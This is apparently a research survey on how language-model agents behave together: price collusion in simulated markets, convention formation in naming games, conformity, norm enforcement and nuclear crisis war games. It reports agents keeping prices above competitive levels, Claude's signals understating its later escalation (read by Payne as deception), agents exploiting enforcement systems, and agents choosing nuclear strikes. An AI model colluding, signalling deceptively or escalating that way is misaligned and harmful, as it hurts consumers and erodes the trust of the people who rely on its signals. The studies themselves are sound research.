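A better test is to force one seller to cut its price and see whether the cut is profitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* copies a running market together with its agents, then makes one seller in the copy cut its price, either by 10% or to whatever would earn it the most that period. The original and the copy then run for several more periods with the same random seeds. The paper counts the rival's response as punishment only if the rival clearly reacts and the cut leaves the undercutter worse off. The second condition is essential because a reaction that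 leaves undercutting profitable doesn't deter it.

Even Calvano and colleagues' forced-cut test can mislead. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites a proof that strategies other than reward-and-punishment schemes can produce the same pattern in the test. Other researchers have obtained high prices from learning programs that cannot punish. Both findings are further examples of equifinality, in which different mechanisms produce the same outcome.

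With language models, one rival explanation is anchoring, in which a price stays near an arbitrary starting point. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Their prices usually fell for about 30 periods and then almost stopped moving.

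In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stopped changing at 3.00. Those sellers earned less than half the competitive profit, while their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium. Sellers running on GPT-5 nano never settled on a price. In 14 of their 20 markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and the sellers' plans contained no profit calculations.

Sellers showed little sign of punishing rivals that undercut them. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude seller, that seller cut its own price in the next period only about one time in five. Undercutting would also have been profitable, since a seller can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50 when the other three charge the monopoly price. These sellers seem to have stopped looking for better prices, which makes them easy for a more capable competitor to exploit. Models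 that reason at length might find the profitable price cut, but they might also be better at colluding.

Keppo and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices matters little for policy, because high prices harm consumers regardless. That is true of a market we are already observing, but we need to know the cause to predict what will happen in a different market.

### Which differences between sellers lower the price?

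Real competitors differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested the effects of such differences with a small, open-weight, 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the same market that Fish and colleagues used. They ran each combination ten times. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 if it was patient and 0 if it was impatient.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
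|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning program, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning program, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
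| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |
| Patient agents of 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |

*Markets with a Q-learning program or five sellers did not settle within 1,000 periods. For these, the price is the lowest one charged in the final period, averaged over runs.*

The impatient pairs found the competitive price, so this model's high prices are not simply a failure to optimise. GPT-5-mini did worse. Its impatient pairs charged 1.05, barely above cost, and its patient pairs charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Neither price makes sense for a seller maximising profit.

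A start-up short of cash and a large chain may well have different time horizons, and the results suggest that this difference would lower prices. But a discount factor of 0 is extreme for an agent that sets prices every day. Few companies would state a discount factor in a prompt, and a model may associate the term with textbook passages in which patient sellers collude.

Many online shops can read each other's prices, so they resemble the pair of agents with equal data. The 7% figure is more relevant to markets where prices are private. It fits the theory that sellers need to detect price cuts to collude, but anchoring could also explain it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without data on its rival chose 1.60 in the second round and stayed there, while the other settled at 1.55.

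A language model agent tried to hold its price steady, but the Q-learning program it competed against kept jumping between prices instead of responding as another language model would. Markets where some sellers still use older pricing software may therefore have some protection against collusion, but they would lose it if every seller switched to language models. Mixing agents of different sizes did not provide this protection, because they reached almost the same price as agents of the same size, although they took more than twice as long.

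**Number of sellers.** Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks down as sellers are added. Their percentages exaggerate the effect because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. By the demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Prices were respectively 46%, 23% and at least 15% above these levels. Four sellers priced as far above the competitive level as two did, and even five kept prices noticeably high.

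The result for three sellers is also ambiguous. The agents charged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price. They may have colluded perfectly or settled on a round number. Fish and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, so that the monopoly price was not always near the same number.

### When competitors buy the same model

Pricing tools from different vendors may run on the same model, because only a few companies make leading models. Competing sellers could even use the same prompt. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT already offered pricing assistants in 2024. The experiments with identical agents are the most relevant to competitors that use the same assistant.

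Using models from different companies does not reliably reduce collusion, because the effect depends on which models are combined. In Lee's experiment, markets with mixed models were not significantly more competitive on average than markets with one model. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92% of the possible gain from collusion, more than either model did alone. Gemini's high opening price helped keep prices high, and the Claude sellers then charged slightly less and earned more. Markets with one seller from each of the four companies captured only 2% on average.

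Sellers may also share instructions that a program has improved. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers the same strategic guidance, which was blank at first. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' records and rewrote the guidance. By the third round, the guidance was to keep a steady discount below the rival's price and avoid identical prices. Prices became more stable, and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level (p = 0.03). The agents behaved similarly in markets not used to improve the guidance.

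Optimisation made high prices steadier and split the profit more evenly, but total profit did not change significantly, so customers did not clearly pay more. The design also favours coordination, because the optimiser has access to both sellers' private records and writes the prompts for both. A vendor that serves two competitors could be in that position. If two companies each optimised their own prompts separately, they might instead end up undercutting each other.

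### Can warnings or penalties bring prices down?

Garra tested three remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1, using seven runs for each. With Fish and colleagues' first prompt and no remedy, the average price was 1.73. Adding a warning to the prompt that a regulator was watching for high prices lowered the average to 1.58.

The second remedy left the prompt alone and reduced the profit that the agent saw:

observed profit = profit − φ × X.

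Here φ is the regulator's estimated chance of detecting the overcharge, which rises when prices have been high for 25 periods, and X is the seller's accumulated overcharge, which gradually fades. The average price fell to 1.51, close to the competitive level, although the agents did not know the formula and their plans showed no clear sign that they had recognised a penalty. A real regulator would find this hard to copy, because the formula uses the exact competitive price, which Garra could calculate only because he had designed the market.

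The third remedy added a seller that charged random prices around 1.47. The agents' average price fell to 1.33, below that market's competitive price of 1.39. A new competitor would lower prices in most markets, so the drop is weak evidence about collusion itself.

Prompts worked much better in another experiment, where Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion and the patient pairs' price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That is far below the competitive price and would leave a seller with almost no profit, so few companies would use such a prompt voluntarily. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it there, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

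Asking a model what it would do cannot replace such tests. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, but GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiment.

### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. We would expect this if the software needs a responsive partner to keep prices high. It also fits the finding that a language model agent paired with a different kind of program stays close to the competitive price.

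The software in that study did not use language models, and it raised margins by less than the simulated agents did. In Keppo and colleagues' simulation, a price rise from 1.47 to 1.80 increases the margin over cost by about 70%, from 0.47 to 0.80, compared with 28% at the petrol stations. One possible reason is that simulated sellers have a single product, constant costs and no manager who can override them.

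Pricing software can also raise prices without collusion. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. So a rise in prices after companies adopt language models would not by itself show that the agents collude.

Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model set prices in a small real shop. These cases show that companies will delegate pricing, but not how competing agents respond to one another. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such deployments were too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

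When such data exist, researchers could compare prices before any seller adopts a language model agent, after one does, and after all do, as Assad and colleagues did for pricing algorithms in petrol retail. The two main explanations for the simulated prices predict different results. A deployed agent usually takes over a product that already has a price. If the agents mostly anchor on existing prices, they should tend to keep that price, even where it is competitive. If they sustain high prices through punishment, prices should climb once every seller has an agent, and if one seller then cuts its price, its rivals should soon cut theirs and make the move unprofitable.

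## Do agents form norms together, or recall them from training?

Sellers in a simulated market may reach the same high price by reacting to one another, or because they run on similar models and start from similar numbers. The same doubt applies to conventions, which are arbitrary behaviours that a whole group shares, such as driving on the left. Several teams report that language model agents develop conventions without anyone directing them. Critics reply that the models may have learned from their training data how such experiments end.

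### How the naming game works

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game, a standard experiment on how a group without a leader settles on a name. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains the results of its last five interactions. The prompt describes a two-player game and does not mention a larger group, so nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

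Suppose four agents each choose between two names, Q and M. After a match, an agent repeats the name it used, and after a mismatch, it switches to its partner's name.

| Pair | Choices | Result | Next choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | Q and M | Mismatch | M and Q |
| Agents 3 and 4 | M and M | Match | M and M |
| Agents 2 and 4 | Q and M | Mismatch | M and Q |

Under this rule the group never agrees, because two mismatched agents swap names and one agent is always left with Q. After a single interaction, agents running on Llama 3.1 followed the rule almost perfectly, repeating a successful name 99.4% of the time and switching after 97.3% of failures. But they remember more interactions than the rule uses. Agent 4 had already matched on M before it met agent 2, and with that history Llama 3.1 kept M 16% of the time. If agent 4 keeps M and agent 2 switches to M as usual, no agent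 is left with Q.

The main experiments used groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names. All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) produced group-wide conventions. All but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

### Preferences that a first-move test misses

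When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups. When the choice was between Q and M, single Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. All 40 Llama 3 groups also settled on M, as did 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of 40 Claude groups, though the Claude result could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.08).

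The bias comes from how the model responds to particular histories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and mismatched both times, chose M next in 85% of trials. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q and then M, chose Q next in only 45%, whereas the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Testing only an agent's first move cannot detect this bias, but giving a single agent these histories could.

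The team also measured how many committed agents, which always play the other name, it takes to overturn a settled convention.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

In a similar experiment with people, about 25% of the group was enough to change the group's norm. Claude's threshold was close, at 21%, but thresholds ranged from 0% to 67% across models and names. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs with a shorter memory. A single figure for how many hostile agents can capture a group would therefore be misleading.

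### Are the agents repeating a known experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that convergence in the simulation is trivial because its code contains a rule from the classic game. Under this rule, agents that match discard every other name they know, which makes the same name likely to win again.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data contamination, which occurs when the experiment being tested is already in a model's training data. Researchers have published on the naming game for decades. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful name. Many, though fewer, also predicted the final convergence.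 Agents that work out a convention could look the same from outside as agents that reproduce a textbook account of one, which is another case of equifinality.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the game. Their original paper suggests a better answer. It describes discarding only for the older rule-based model, whereas a language model agent sees the full list every time and repeats a successful name without being forced to.

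The researchers argue that the models do not recognise the experiment from their training data. When asked whether the opponent was one player or a population, several models all answered that it was one player. Most research on the naming game concerns populations, so this is some evidence that the models were not recalling that research. They may still have been recalling advice about two-player games.

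They add that such advice would not produce consensus, because if every agent locked in the first name that worked, different pairs would stay on different names. The four-agent example supports this claim, since even agents that switch after each failure only swap names. The agents' knowledge of the textbook strategy therefore doesn't explain how a whole group agrees.

The success of committed minorities is weaker evidence that agents form norms together. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following a script would keep the established name. But an agent that had learned to copy its partner after a mismatch would also give way to a persistent minority.

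Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. This is stronger evidence against recall, because a model repeating the textbook advice to keep a name that works would have stayed with Q. Collective bias is also hard to explain as recall of published results, since none favors M over Q. The bias also appeared with random six-character strings and in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training.

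The reply makes it unlikely that the groups are simply replaying a published outcome. It does not show that the agents' strategies are independent of what the models have read, and perhaps no experiment on an off-the-shelf model could. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a completely new game, but researchers would need to find out how people play it. The human comparison matters less if the aim is to learn about AI agents.

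A model that recognises a game may not use what it knows about it. Bin Tareaf asked the models in the SILICA benchmark whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured.

### What happened when each agent saw the names in its own order

SILICA includes a naming game with 24 agents and ten names. It counts a convention as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, and six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the rule can detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept full records for five of these six, and for each of them, all of the first 20 interactions matched on the first name in the list. The classic rule-based agents needed a median of 2,076 interactions to form a convention. He concluded at first that the models were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating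 one.

However, every agent had received the names in the same order, and when the program could not read a reply, it recorded the first name. Agents that habitually chose the top item would therefore have agreed instantly. Bin Tareaf ran the game again with a separate random order for each agent, and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times longer. The five that had agreed instantly now needed 75 to 129 interactions. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three runs, and took 14 to 24 times longer when it did.

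The finding that these groups form conventions still holds, because it concerns only the outcome. The explanation changed because agents that saw the names in the same order had no need to adjust their choices. Without that shared order, they sometimes mismatched and had to adjust. The fast models still settled on the same name as before, so they seem to already share a preference for the name itself as well as its position.

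Agents that share a preference can agree often without interacting. If each agent, acting alone, picks name i with probability pᵢ, two agents match with probability Σ pᵢ². For ten equally likely names, this is 10%. If agents pick one name 90% of the time, it is about 81%. To find out how much agreement comes from interaction, researchers should therefore measure what agents choose alone and subtract the match rate expected from those choices.

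Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the names for every agent at every interaction from the start, so list order cannot explain their results. Together, the two studies are better evidence than either alone that interaction contributes to convergence. But SILICA's failures to converge also depend on the setup. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention in the standard game but always did when its agents had a self-interested persona.

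### What changes in larger groups

Some of the same researchers followed up with *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, which let them simulate thousands of agents without calling the models again. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference an agent had on its own, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where a single agent had none. For example, Llama 3.1 agents slightly favoured "straight" over "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

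Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a threshold size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on 20 agents might therefore show only a mild tendency toward an outcome that would be certain in a deployment of 10,000.

In the naming game, agents learn about the group only through their partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent a list of everyone's current choice between two meaningless options. The agents had no memory, reward or instruction to agree. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing option A followed

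P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, and β is the "majority force". If 60 of 100 agents choose A, then m = 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the majority hardly grows. With β = 3, it chooses A 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement was practical only up to a certain group size. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. When the study appeared in a journal in August 2026, De Marzo told Öz that it showed "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

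Conformity can also hold a group in a position that its members would not choose on their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, and added a term h for the model's own leaning:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

With β = 2, their theory predicts that a large group can stay stuck on the opinion it disfavours if h is below about 0.27. At that value, an agent facing an evenly divided group would choose its favoured opinion 74% of the time. For Google's Gemma 3 27B and a Gemini model, about 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one case, the team added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group had adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents were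 gone, although no agent remembered them.

Calling this "misalignment" overstates the result, since the opinions included pizza against pasta and many disputed political questions. The prompt also gave agents no information except the others' choices, and the two commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. An agent with a task and evidence might conform less. Some might still conform when there is a right answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies in which majority pressure led models to give wrong answers and adopt unsafe values.

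Other social mechanisms depend on who meets whom. Wu and Xiao, whose August 2026 study includes the gossip experiment described earlier, compared pairs of rule-based societies that differed in one structural feature:

| Mechanism | What happens as the group grows |
|---|---|
| Returning favours to randomly assigned partners | Collapses between 20 and 40 agents, because partners rarely meet again |
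| Returning favours to fixed neighbours | Stays the same from 10 to 100,000 agents |
| Consensus when agents sample the whole group | Holds at every size |
| Consensus when agents sample only neighbours on a ring | Freezes into separate blocks from about 30 agents |

They also found that the population size at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts. Researchers can often read these quantities from a simulation's code, which helps them judge the simulation, but they have to measure how language models respond to the messages. When a prompt gave only the number of agents that had reported a partner, the stated population size had no detectable further effect, but it did have an effect when the prompt also gave the percentage. A reputation system might therefore work differently in a large market depending on whether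 it displays "five complaints" or "0.5% of users complained".

### Norms that cost something to follow

Agreement on a name is easy to keep because an agent that departs from it alone only loses points. A fishing limit is harder to keep because each fisher gains by breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it, usually at some loss to themselves. Evidence that agents agree on names is therefore weak evidence that they would restrain themselves for the common good.

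*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for a norm that do not assume human psychology. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. That uniformity must depend, now or in the past, on agents rewarding or punishing one another. Repeated runs under similar conditions must also be able to settle on different behaviours, as countries settled on different sides of the road for driving. By the third test, the Llama 3 groups that chose M in all 40 runs did not have a norm, even though their members influenced one another. The same applies to any of Flint and colleagues' groups large enough to have only one outcome.

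Results from experiments on costly norms are less impressive than those from the naming game. The option to punish lowered contributions in several SILICA models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group without sanctions and one in which an agent could pay one token to take three from another. Models trained to reason tended to free-ride, benefiting from others' contributions without making their own.

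Some teams build more of the institution into the experiment themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents sharing a resource receive one prompt each round to propose a rule and another to vote on the proposals. They then judge whether others have complied and can punish them. This tests whether agents can operate a system of rules, but not whether they would create one unprompted. Anagnou and Salge similarly criticize researchers in the field for often writing the stakes into the prompt, which prevents them from discovering which stakes the models would act on without being told.

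Learning an existing norm is also difficult. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed agents in settings where some common behaviours governed access and others were pointless habits, and agents often copied both. When the researchers penalised the pointless habits, norm-following and task accuracy both fell steeply in nearly all the models, by more than half in Gemma 4 31B. An agent that understood the norm should have dropped only the pointless habits, so what had looked like learning a norm was mostly indiscriminate imitation.

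Enforcement can create its own problems. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents competing for rewards in three simulated environments. Misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to. Systems designed with such exploitation in mind resisted it and still penalised violations. Enforcement can also depend on the size of the society. In a society of eight language model agents that Wu and Xiao seeded with one selfish member, reports about misbehaviour led to ten sanctions. With 64 agents, the reports reached none of the 945 decisions. The sanctions were refusals to donate, which save the punisher money, so punishment that costs the punisher money might be rarer still.

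### What carries over to deployed agents

Agreement that comes from shared training is a flaw in a simulation only when the agents represent people, as with the lack of variety discussed earlier. Deployed agents that run on the same model also share its tendencies, so they can act alike without communicating.

Suppose a factory closes and thousands of purchasing agents look for another supplier. If they run on the same model and a website shows them all the same ranked list, many may order from the first supplier at once. The shared list order that misled Bin Tareaf would then be a real cause of the problem. Blocking communication between the agents would not help, but showing each agent the list in a different order might. If the agents were instead copying what others had bought, the website could hide the sales figures.

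Using several models may help less than it seems. Flint and colleagues found that groups running on different models sometimes settled on opposite words. But across the 100 opinion pairs in the conformity study, most models leaned broadly the same way, which De Marzo and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals. The naming-game and conformity experiments also used one model per group, so they do not show how a mixed group would behave.

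The method can carry over, but the exact numbers probably won't, since critical minorities and group limits vary so much between models and many of the models tested are now old. A company could give its agents a choice from their real work and run them alone, then together, and then together with each list of options shuffled. High agreement among agents run alone would point to shared training, while agreement that appears only when they interact would point to conformity or learning. Records of agents in use, such as records of norms on Moltbook, rarely allow this comparison, because those agents share both their training and what they read.

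## What do simulated crises and towns show about conflict between agents?

In the naming game, both agents gain when they agree. Other simulations set agents against one another, and these have produced some of the field's most alarming results, including simulated governments that use nuclear weapons and a town of ten agents with 683 recorded crimes. The researchers chose which actions the agents could take, which characters they played and what counted as winning, and those choices explain much of the violence, but not all of it.

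### From early war games to a longer crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models controlled invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases these races ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed.

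In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) objects that such studies typically use single decisions or simple payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning. Payne's own tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. In every game, one agent led State Alpha, which had the stronger nuclear arsenal, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army.

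Each turn has three stages. The agent first assesses the situation, including its opponent's honesty, and then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it signals what it intends to do and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time.

The actions form a ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each option has a number that the agents cannot see. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0, and all-out conventional war is 100. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, a threat to destroy major cities is 850, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres is 1,000.

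| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above (nuclear signalling) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above (tactical use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (strategic threat) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

*Share of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself.*

The second row overstates how often the agents used nuclear weapons. The ladder ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike, so an agent that only made the threat also counts as having passed 450. Payne's statement that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use has the same problem.

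No agent chose any of the eight options below zero, which range from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any agent took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When agents de-escalated, they only reduced their level of violence.

### What the scoring rewarded

The game's rules gave agents little reason to make concessions. After each turn, the program adjusts a balance of territory. In simplified notation,

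change in A's favour = k × (a − b),

where a and b are the two sides' levels on the ladder and k is a positive number. If the rival chooses 100, an agent that answers with 175 gains ground, one that answers with 80 loses a little, and one that offers a ceasefire (−15) loses more. Whatever the rival does, a higher level usually gains more territory that turn. (One exception is that threats at 850 and 950 count as only 350 until someone has reached 450.)

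Escalation can hurt both sides, because combat wears down their forces and the game ends in mutual destruction if both choose 1,000 in the same turn. But a side wins as soon as the balance reaches 5 points in its favour. If only one side launches an all-out attack and reaches 5 points by doing so, the game ends before the other can retaliate. Real nuclear powers have to expect retaliation, which is a large part of what deters them.

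The scenario texts also discouraged accommodation. In one, agents read that appearing weak would cause allies to defect. In another, they read that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne calls the absence of accommodation "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation. A simpler explanation is that the rules never rewarded concessions. The result would be better evidence about the models if concessions had sometimes helped, for example by ending a crisis that was hurting both sides.

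### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak on the ladder was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak rose to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

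Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may become dangerously aggressive when time is short, and suggests that GPT-5.2's safety training sets a high threshold for escalation but no absolute limit. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that explanation. The rules also explain part of the change, since an agent can neither recover territory nor suffer retaliation after the final turn. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing on the final turn, wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover", and then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

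The games with deadlines also had different subjects from those without. They concerned a feared first strike, the survival of a regime, a scarce resource and a military standoff, while the others concerned alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that this difference makes it impossible to fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but it is one comparison among many. The change in escalation is clearer, since GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight appearances with a deadline and in one of six without. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether time pressure or the story was responsible.

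### Accidents that look like decisions

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident rule escalated the action it had chosen. When an agent chooses a nuclear-level action (125 or above), the program has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, depending on how the agent rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the agent that had the accident learns that it was unintended.

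In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), from which any accident leads to all-out war (1,000). In the other, it chose several tactical strikes (725), and the program moved it up three steps, the maximum. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that told agents to strike first. A headline saying that two of the three models chose nuclear annihilation would therefore be wrong, although GPT-5.2's choices were still extreme.

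The rule also complicates the evidence of deception. On the decisive turn of the second of these games, GPT-5.2 both signaled and chose 725, and the accident raised it to 1,000. Payne nevertheless describes the game as one in which GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it.

Claude is the paper's main example of deception. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but 70% of its actions between levels 200 and 500 went further than it had signaled. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it later. However, grouping turns by the level of the action produces some of this pattern automatically, because an unusually high action is more likely to exceed its signal than fall below it. Each side also sees the other's signal only after both have acted, so a false signal can damage or build a reputation but cannot mislead an opponent about the current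 turn.

Agents had 46 accidents and never told an opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Two automated systems in a real dispute might also treat each other's malfunctions as hostile acts, so designers could give them a reliable way to report faults.

### Characters supplied by the researcher

Each agent received a description of the leader it was playing. Alpha's president was cautious and concerned about his image. Beta's premier was unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". In several games, Gemini's reasoning described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman theory" of appearing irrational to frighten opponents. In one passage, Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase copied from the leader's description.

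Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the three models behaved differently when given the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the descriptions alone did not determine the outcome. It doesn't show that Gemini would be erratic without a description, because models may also differ in how strongly they act out an assigned role.

The opponent mattered too. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns, with nuclear escalation by the fourth, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing was played only once, and the scenarios differed, but the contrast is a reason to test the combinations of agents that might meet in practice.

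### Calibration against people

Payne argues that simulations like this are a powerful tool for studying strategy, "but only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning". He compares the agents with people only informally, by identifying ideas in their reasoning from Kahn, from Thomas Schelling's work on threats and from Robert Jervis's on misperception. The models' training data very probably include these authors or discussions of them, so the models may be recalling these ideas. Experiments in which human experts play the same game as the models, like the one by Lamparth and colleagues, would be a better basis for calibration. History can't provide much, because no nuclear-armed great powers have ever used nuclear weapons on each other.

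This kind of calibration is useful when the simulated agents stand in for people. Researchers who want to know how AI systems behave in a crisis should instead compare the simulation with the systems governments use.

### Single recommendations

Jensen and colleagues tested models in a role closer to those systems. They cast eight models as advisers on nuclear decisions and gave them 76 crisis scenarios. In each scenario, the model had to recommend one of three options: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times between July and October 2026, with the options in random order.

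Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear force more often, in 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider these results consistent with the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945. Payne had concluded that the taboo did not impede the models.

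The two studies conflict less than these statements suggest, because one counts answers and the other counts games. If an agent takes an action with probability r each time it chooses, the chance that the action occurs at least once in n choices is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one, and at 9%, 95% would. Payne's counts imply that the agents chose a level of 450 or above between 4% and 11% of the time. Out of about 650 choices, the paper lists 28 at those levels that were followed by another turn, and at most 42 more could have come on final turns. This calculation is rough because choices within a crisis affect one another, but it shows how an action that is rare in a benchmark can become likely over a long crisis.

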